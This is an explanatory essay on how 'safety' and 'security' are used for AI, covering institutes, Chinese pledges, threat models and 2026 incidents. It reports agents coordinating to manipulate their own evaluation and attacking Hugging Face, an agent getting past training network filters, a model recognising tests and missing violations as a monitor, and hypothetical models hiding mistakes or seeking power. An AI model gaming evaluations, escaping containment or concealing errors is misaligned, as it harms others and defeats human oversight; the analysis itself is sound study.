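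In late 2026 the AI Security Institute was still part of the science and technology department and had more than 100 technical staff. Its website listed "safeguards, alignment, and control" among the solutions it was working on. One recent study found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The persuasion experiments show that "security" is a loose category for sorting these subjects. The 2023 plan listed persuasion twice, as something criminals could use and as a harm to society. A chatbot that changes voters' minds fits both descriptions, so research on it could continue under the new name. Research on a chatbot that treats people with foreign names worse is harder to present as defending the country.

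The strongest evidence on loss of control is the letter the institute's directors sent to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI might improve faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors of a security institute still used "safety" for the techniques relevant to loss of control.

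A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), gives more of the letter's contents. In the institute's evaluations, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. These are alignment and oversight problems, with no outside attacker involved.

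The letter also covers an incident that fits both "safety" and "security". In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Security" fits because Hugging Face suffered an ordinary break-in, and "safety" fits because OpenAI failed to control its own software.

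Research on loss of control therefore continued after 2025, and the institute's leaders now give it a very prominent place. It is harder to tell whether the research grew, because a website and a letter don't show how the institute divides its money and staff. The leaders probably emphasized it in the letter more because of what the models did in 2026 than because of the choice of name.

### The American institute

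In February 2025 Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that the US AI Safety Institute might soon lose staff. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety" without adding "security", but the department still told the centre to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The main subjects of the British and American institutes' remits overlap heavily, even though their names now share little except "AI".

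Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he feared people would come to see AI safety as censorship, as they had with social media moderation. He pointed out that AI safety also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He doubted the new names would change much, mainly because he thought the earlier work had been "largely ineffective anyway".

### Languages with one word

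A Chinese translator would struggle to report Kyle's renaming of the institute, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Translated directly, "AI Security Institute" would be the same as the old name. *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻*, a 2024 newsletter from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, is about a meeting of AI safety institutes. It calls them "AI *anquan* research institutes" and uses the same word for international security.

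German *Sicherheit* and Danish *sikkerhed* can each mean either safety or security. The Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026) introduces the British letter under the headline *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* ("They know the most about AI-sikkerhed in the world"), which would have been equally correct before the renaming. The German post on the letter calls the institute's evaluations "Sicherheitstests". That word alone doesn't show whether the testers were looking for intruders or for dangerous behaviour, but the post describes the tests, which makes the meaning clear.

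Speakers of these languages usually add another word to show which meaning they intend. German engineers distinguish *IT-Sicherheit* from *funktionale Sicherheit*, which concerns machines that could hurt someone if their controls fail. Chinese has "network *anquan*" for cybersecurity and "data *anquan*" for data security. The Chinese think tank CAICT, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), contrasts both with "AI *anquan*", which it considers harder to test and to defend. But "AI *anquan*" has no further word to show whether it means safety or security.

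Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) translates the Chinese phrase as "AI safety/security" wherever its meaning is unclear. The report separates safety from security by the direction of harm and concentrates on safety. It treats the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons as a safety topic, while acknowledging that some people would call it security. Kyle gave both as examples of security. A translator who understands exactly what the Chinese text means can therefore still mislead readers by choosing one English word.

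### The Chinese companies' pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a voluntary pledge on AI *anquan*. They promised to set up responsible teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and can't do. The English version is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). (One English copy lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", because somebody translated the company's Chinese name.)

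CnAISDA's expanded version, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), followed in July 2025. The Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan*, but the English title has become "Security and Safety Commitments Framework". The text appeared in both languages, so readers can see how the translators rendered *anquan* each time.

| Chinese phrase | Word for word | Published English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全团队 | *anquan* team | security and safety teams |
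| 安全性和可靠性测试 | *anquan* and reliability tests | safety and reliability evaluations |
| 基础设施安全 | infrastructure *anquan* | infrastructure security |
| 安全隐患 | hidden *anquan* dangers | security vulnerabilities |

Translating the Chinese phrase as "vulnerabilities" is defensible, because a penetration test would find the dangers in question. But the phrase could equally describe a blocked fire exit, while "vulnerabilities" suggests an adversary.

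The first commitment uses *anquan* six times in Chinese. The 2025 translators wrote both "safety" and "security" every time, while the 2024 English version used only "safety" in four of those places, including the promise to establish "safety teams". A company whose only relevant staff protect its servers could honestly say in Chinese that it has an *anquan* team, but an English reader of the 2024 version would expect that team to check whether the company's models are dangerous.

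The 2024 version also promised to assess "security risks", including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in new uses of AI. Two months later, Kyle set bias aside as not a matter of security. Calling these "safety risks" would have caused less confusion. The 2025 version of the commitment replaces all three examples with a reference to people abusing AI in high-risk settings. The English title became more accurate, but the text lost its clearest reference to loss of control.

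Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the 2024 pledge with the Seoul Commitments, which leading AI companies had made that May. He found similar promises on red teaming and openness, sometimes in identical language, and called this a "surprising consensus". He also found a large difference: the Seoul Commitments are built around red lines, levels of danger that a model must not cross, and the Chinese pledge has none. The Chinese pledge includes more on protecting data and infrastructure, and on releasing open models.

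Someone who reads only the English headings could miss that difference. Suppose an American company and a Chinese one both promise "safety testing with red teams". Both would keep the promise even if the American testers asked the model how to make nerve gas and the Chinese testers asked it about Taiwan's elections. Translating the term as "security" throughout would make the opposite mistake more likely. Readers might take the pledge for a document about hackers and overlook any concern it shares with Western safety researchers.

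The organisation behind the 2025 version is called a "development and *anquan* research network" in Chinese, but the English name it chose, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts safety before development. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, present the organisation as a counterpart to the institutes in other countries.

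### Political control and catastrophic risk

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks that much of the apparent agreement is imaginary. His main evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, also in the name of AI *anquan*. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had helped with the standards.

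Colville also looked at sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, and found that the questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots recommended none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's recommended some alongside official initiatives.

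The standards are strong evidence because a company can't legally launch a chatbot in China until it has satisfied the regulator. The sample questions that supplement them have less authority, and a few questions to three chatbots are a small test. When companies test their chatbots for *anquan* to meet the standards, they have to test for political obedience, whatever else they look for. The word's ambiguity hides this mainly from foreigners, because the companies know what the regulator wants them to test.

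Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the same regulator released in September 2025. The framework still gives a lot of attention to political content, but it also warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and it recommends "circuit breakers" in case people lose control of a system. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese professor who wrote an official explanation of the framework, considered these extreme risks one of its most important additions.

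The breadth of *anquan* may have helped here, because officials already responsible for AI *anquan* could add weapons and loss of control to their list without asking for a new mandate or adopting a foreign term. But they might have added these risks even if Chinese had separate words for safety and security. Models had become more capable by then, and China had already discussed such risks abroad when it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

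Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control sensitive content rather than to reduce catastrophic risk, and they expect this to continue. The framework is only guidance, but they think China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards quickly. They also think it is aimed mostly at Chinese officials and companies, which makes it less likely to be just a diplomatic gesture.

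The two accounts are compatible because Colville describes what a company must do before it can launch a chatbot, while Sheehan and Singer describe what officials have begun to worry about. Those worries had not made the government cautious about AI in general by July 2026, when Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* reported that Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down. The regulator would give better evidence of a change by refusing to approve a chatbot because it helps people make a pathogen, as it already can when a chatbot gives the wrong answer about Taiwan.

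## Where do security and alignment researchers misunderstand each other?

People who share a language can misunderstand each other in the same way. Suppose the shop asks two consultants, one from computer security and one from alignment research, for a threat model of its assistant. Each produces what their own field calls a threat model. The security consultant describes the sender in case C, who wants other customers' details and can write text but can't reach the shop's computers. The alignment consultant describes a possible future in which the shop buys a more capable assistant, trains it on sales and customer ratings, and lets it run refunds and advertising. The assistant then learns to hide its mistakes from the manager, because the mistakes she notices lower its score.

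### Two kinds of threat model

Alignment researchers had settled into the second usage by 2022, when DeepMind's safety team published *Threat Model Literature Review*. It summarises several accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, such as permanent human disempowerment. Joseph Carlsmith's account has six claims, the first being that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and understand their own position in the world. He gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He would raise this by a couple of percentage points because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims are false.

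In Ajeya Cotra's account, a company in a hurry trains an imaginary model called Alex with human feedback on many kinds of tasks and takes only basic precautions. Alex learns that appearing well behaved earns more reward, and it seeks power once human control weakens. The review praises this account for being clear about its assumptions.

Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into two parts. A development model explains how people come to build very powerful AI, and a risk model explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Security specialists rarely need the first part, because nobody disputes that attackers exist. In alignment, much of the argument is about whether an AI would ever have goals its makers didn't want, so a threat model has to explain where those goals come from. The DeepMind review criticises Carlsmith's account for lacking a development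 model. Shah concedes in the slides that the field didn't yet have compelling examples of either part.

The two kinds of document also have different uses. A security threat model helps people choose defences for a particular system, whereas the DeepMind team wanted to choose better research projects, according to *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a companion post to the review. A security specialist who expects a list of permissions and things to protect could dismiss the review as speculation. An alignment researcher could object that the security consultant's page treats the assistant as a passive tool that only outsiders can turn against the shop. Both would be right about what is missing. The shop could combine the two approaches by asking what the assistant could access, and who would notice, if it learned to hide its mistakes.

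### When the model is the adversary

An adversary is normally a person or group. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, people working for governments, and malicious insiders. In 2025 Anthropic extended the last category by comparing models that act against the organisation using them to insider threats, the security term for people who misuse access their organisation gave them.

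Comparing a model to an insider is useful because security staff already know how to limit what an insider can do. They restrict access, keep logs and require two people to approve important decisions. These measures don't depend on the employee's good character, so they also make sense for a model whose training may not have made it trustworthy.

But some of these measures work less well for models. Suppose two employees each approve 1% of fraudulent payments by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one fraudulent payment in 10,000. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so requiring a second copy's approval might hardly reduce the 1% error rate. An organisation can also deter an employee with the threat of dismissal or prison, while a developer changes a model's behaviour mainly by changing its training.

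"Adversary" can also sound like a claim that the model is malicious. An alignment researcher may mean only that engineers should design the system as if the model were trying to defeat it, much as image researchers used an imaginary attacker to stand for the worst case. The worst case matters because a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains. A model can also fail every time without malice. The program that drove its boat in circles did so because its training had searched for whatever scored well.

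The word may matter in court too. Qi and colleagues write that a US company could be liable if it used no guardrails and its model caused harm. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its guardrails, the user's act might sever the causal link between the company and the harm. A company would probably find it much harder to blame its own model, and Air Canada lost when it tried something similar with its chatbot.

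### Is alignment a kind of safety?

Khlaaf treats alignment as a requirement, so a developer who has aligned a model still has to look for the harm it could cause. Khlaaf thinks confusing these two tasks has let AI developers "abdicate safety", because they can present a system as safe when it does what they intended. When engineers find a risk too high, they add a separate safety function and set a limit on how often it may fail.

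In the shop, a safety function could be a small program that compares every refund promise with the written policy. If the assistant invents a rule in one conversation in 500, and the program misses one invented rule in 100, a false promise reaches a customer about once in 50,000 conversations. The shop can reduce false promises this way without knowing anything about the assistant's values.

Alignment researchers' best reply uses Khlaaf's own definition of safety, which covers both harm from a system's intended purpose and harm from failures that arise while trying to achieve that purpose. A model that pursues goals its developer never wanted is a failure of the second kind, and most of the stories in the DeepMind review are about such failures. The objection therefore works against the claim that an aligned model must be safe, but not against the claim that a misaligned one may be dangerous.

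Safety functions may also become less reliable as the model improves. The figure of one in 50,000 holds only if the assistant's errors are independent of the program's blind spots. If the shop trains the assistant on customer ratings, and customers reward the false promises that reach them, the assistant may learn to phrase its promises in ways the program misses. The shop would then need to change what the assistant learns as well as check what it writes. Khlaaf acknowledges that many of the usual methods for gaining confidence in software, such as formal verification, don't yet transfer to these models, which makes it harder to rely on engineering alone.

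A sensible compromise is to treat alignment as one way to reduce a particular hazard, roughly as OpenAI now does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 page filed under "Safety", lists model alignment alongside sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), monitoring, and safeguards that block harmful uses.

### One incident, three descriptions

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was doing a search task as part of its training. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their tool use, until 1 October.

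People described the incident in terms from several fields. In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI blamed a "gap in our controls" and said its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which would investigate an event like this as an accident or near miss. IANS itself wrote of a "security gap". During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which has a section on investigating "misalignment incidents".

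| Description | What it suggests went wrong | What it suggests doing | What that could leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | The network controls had a hole | Close the hole and look for others | The agent may still look for holes |
| Accident | Safeguards failed without anyone intending it | Estimate how often this happens and add independent safeguards | Why the agent tried to get past them |
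| Misalignment | Training produced behaviour that OpenAI didn't want | Find out why and change the training | The hole is still there |

These descriptions are compatible. The agent reached the internet because it tried to get past the filter and the filter failed. "Breach" refers to the filter's failure and "misalignment" to the agent's attempt, and anyone who addresses only one of these problems leaves the other in place.

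"Breach" is also slightly odd here, because it usually means an outsider got in. If the direction of harm separates safety from security, keeping a model inside its environment is a safety matter, like keeping radiation inside a nuclear plant.

The most dramatic description was TechSpot's headline, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). As far as is known, an agent with a search task reached an outside service, and it may have done so only because live information would help it finish. "Escaped" suggests more than this, either that the model wanted its freedom or that a copy of it was now running somewhere else. Getting past a restriction would still be a serious failure, whatever the agent's reason.

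The choice of words doesn't seem to have limited OpenAI's response. IANS reports that the company planned to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red teaming before it resumed. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company decided to stop giving frontier models any internet access during training. TechSpot's headline had also mentioned a failed kill switch, and by November OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of these are containment measures, which would make sense whether the cause was a bad goal, a badly designed task or an ordinary error.

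Wording may matter more when companies talk to the public. After an earlier pause in August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, quickly turning an admission of misalignment into a comparison between competitors. The leading companies had meanwhile agreed to call slowing down in general "pacing", which Axios considered a blander term.

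OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* places "misaligned model activity" under cybersecurity policy. Its main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to target it. The paper recommends that governments require AI developers, businesses that use AI, and individual users to secure the systems they control. This is reasonable, since human criminals could use the same weaknesses, but it would also give companies in Hugging Face's position some of the responsibility for a failure that began inside OpenAI. Calling the incident an alignment failure would keep more attention on the developer. The paper does include better alignment and monitoring among its remedies.

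### How the groups work together

Funding bodies have sometimes separated safety research from security research. Qi and colleagues report that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded that research through a different programme. A researcher who wanted to study both accidental failures of the shop's assistant and deliberate attacks on it would have had to present part of the project to each programme.

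They also counted words in the Llama 2 technical report and found 299 matches for "safety" but only five for "security", none of them about the security of AI. They take this as a sign that developers neglect security. The count is weak evidence of neglect, because a company can test its model against hostile prompts and call the work safety testing. It is better evidence that the two fields would look for the same results under different headings.

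For a closer view of daily work, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The participants included company employees, contractors, university researchers and a risk management expert. The 15 main interviews averaged 46 minutes, and the researchers used 266 codes to label recurring points.

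The two contractors described red teaming as security work. One spoke of "simulating adversarial hackers" to find bugs in networks and systems. Company employees more often described it as judging how a system and its users respond. The risk expert compared the job to content moderation, and one university researcher compared red teams to security guards who protect AI systems from harmful information.

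In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and suggested repairs, so red and blue teams were largely no longer separate. Combining the roles might help security and alignment specialists understand each other, because someone who has to fix a failure soon learns whether a network setting or the model's training caused it. But it also removes the independent opponent that makes a security exercise a realistic test.

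Many of the problems participants described had little to do with vocabulary. One contractor's managers first thought that the false weather disasters his team had generated might help promote their product. Later they angrily ordered the team to stop attacking because they wanted a good result. "They want the blue team to win," the contractor said. A social media company divided a list of keywords among four people, who discussed only the keywords they had. Eleven of 15 participants had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. When the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, participants named groups including teenagers, gullible people and the customers of one shopping platform.

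The study is limited as evidence about security and alignment because the researchers were studying organisations and didn't compare the two professions. More than half of the participants also had less than a year's experience, and the contrast between contractors and employees depends on only two contractors. A direct test would give security and alignment researchers the same account of the September incident and ask each group what caused it and what to fix first. Counting how often the two fields cite each other would also help, though researchers can cite a paper and still misunderstand its terms.

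### Dividing failures by intent

Lin and colleagues try to reduce the confusion by using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. This works well for two of the shop's cases. Case A is a safety failure, like their example of a chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice because of gaps in its training data. Case C is a security failure because somebody deliberately planted the hidden text.

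Whether Case B counts as a security problem or a safety problem depends on whether the customer was lying about the manager. Suppose 100 customers claim that a manager approved a late refund, and 30 of them are lying. Even if the shop knew which ones, it would gain little by sending 30 transcripts to a security team and 70 to a safety team, because both teams would want the refund software to check for a real approval. Intent is more useful for predicting what happens next, because the liars will try another story if the first one stops working, and may tell their friends what worked.

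OpenAI's pause is harder to classify under this scheme. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem, so the September incident would belong to safety, along with software bugs. Yet OpenAI responded largely with network restrictions and red teaming, which Lin and colleagues assign to security. They compare AI safety to a building's structure and AI security to its locks, and point out that a fire suppression system needs protection from tampering. The tampering in their analogy comes from an attacker, so the analogy doesn't cover an AI system that learns to get around its own security controls.

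Researchers may find it more useful to ask whether the source of the failure adapts to the defence, as Eve does in Lin and colleagues' checksum example.

| Event | Category by intent | Does the source of the failure adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | Safety | No, unless training rewards such answers |
| B: customer lies | Security | Yes |
| B: customer misremembers | Safety | No |
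| C: hidden text | Security | Yes |
| OpenAI's agent reaches the internet | Safety | Possibly, if closing one gap leads it to look for another |

Engineers can use this question to judge whether they can rely on past failure rates, without having to decide whether a model has intentions. It doesn't fully replace the older distinctions, because it doesn't identify who gets hurt, and the shop still needs to know whether a customer lied before it calls the police.

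### Planning for both

Qi and colleagues accept that people will go on disagreeing about definitions, and ask anyone who manages AI risks to state explicitly that the work covers both safety and security. They cite medical devices as a precedent. The US regulator already had a framework for managing the risks of these devices, and "safety" could have covered hacking, but that wasn't enough to make manufacturers plan for it. The regulator had to issue separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022.

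Developers also measure loss differently in the two fields. In safety work they often try to minimise the average loss over the inputs they expect, while in security they try to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause. Suppose one version of the shop's assistant invents a refund rule in one ordinary conversation in 500, but a particular sentence always gets it to grant a late refund. Another version invents a rule in one conversation in 100, but no sentence gets a late refund more than 5% of the time. The first version is better for honest customers, but the second is better once the sentence becomes public, and a single "safety score" would hide this trade-off.

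Keeping the two calculations apart also makes it easier to judge safeguards fairly. Qi and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests can still reduce accidental harm, though people sometimes dismiss this training because jailbreaks defeat it. They cite a 2019 study of image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped with ordinary distortions.

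Critics of jailbreak research point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are often naive and impractical. Defenders of the research reply that, from a security point of view, the guardrail failed whether or not the instructions work, and that learning to protect guardrails now could help when models can give better instructions. This is a good reason to study guardrails if the lessons carry over to later models, but it doesn't show that every successful jailbreak is dangerous today.

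Adding "and security" to a plan helps only if people agree on what they are securing. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a cybersecurity practitioner complains that people worried about AI safety mostly use "AI security" to mean keeping other countries from stealing the leading companies' models. Preventing theft protects the company that builds the model, but a company with perfectly guarded servers could still sell the shop an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in white text. The practitioner fears that this focus on theft will draw attention away from weaknesses peculiar to machine learning.

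Alignment researchers have nonetheless learned a lot from security, especially the habit of distrusting a defence until somebody has tried hard to break it. Without that habit, developers might still believe the original results for the 12 defences that researchers broke in 2025. But it can also make people judge simple measures that prevent accidents too harshly, which is why Qi and colleagues want separate scores.

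Safety engineering has contributed the habit of writing assumptions down. OpenAI's safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the internet. Because the company had written these assumptions down, its staff could identify which one about the network had failed and stop other training that depended on it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.
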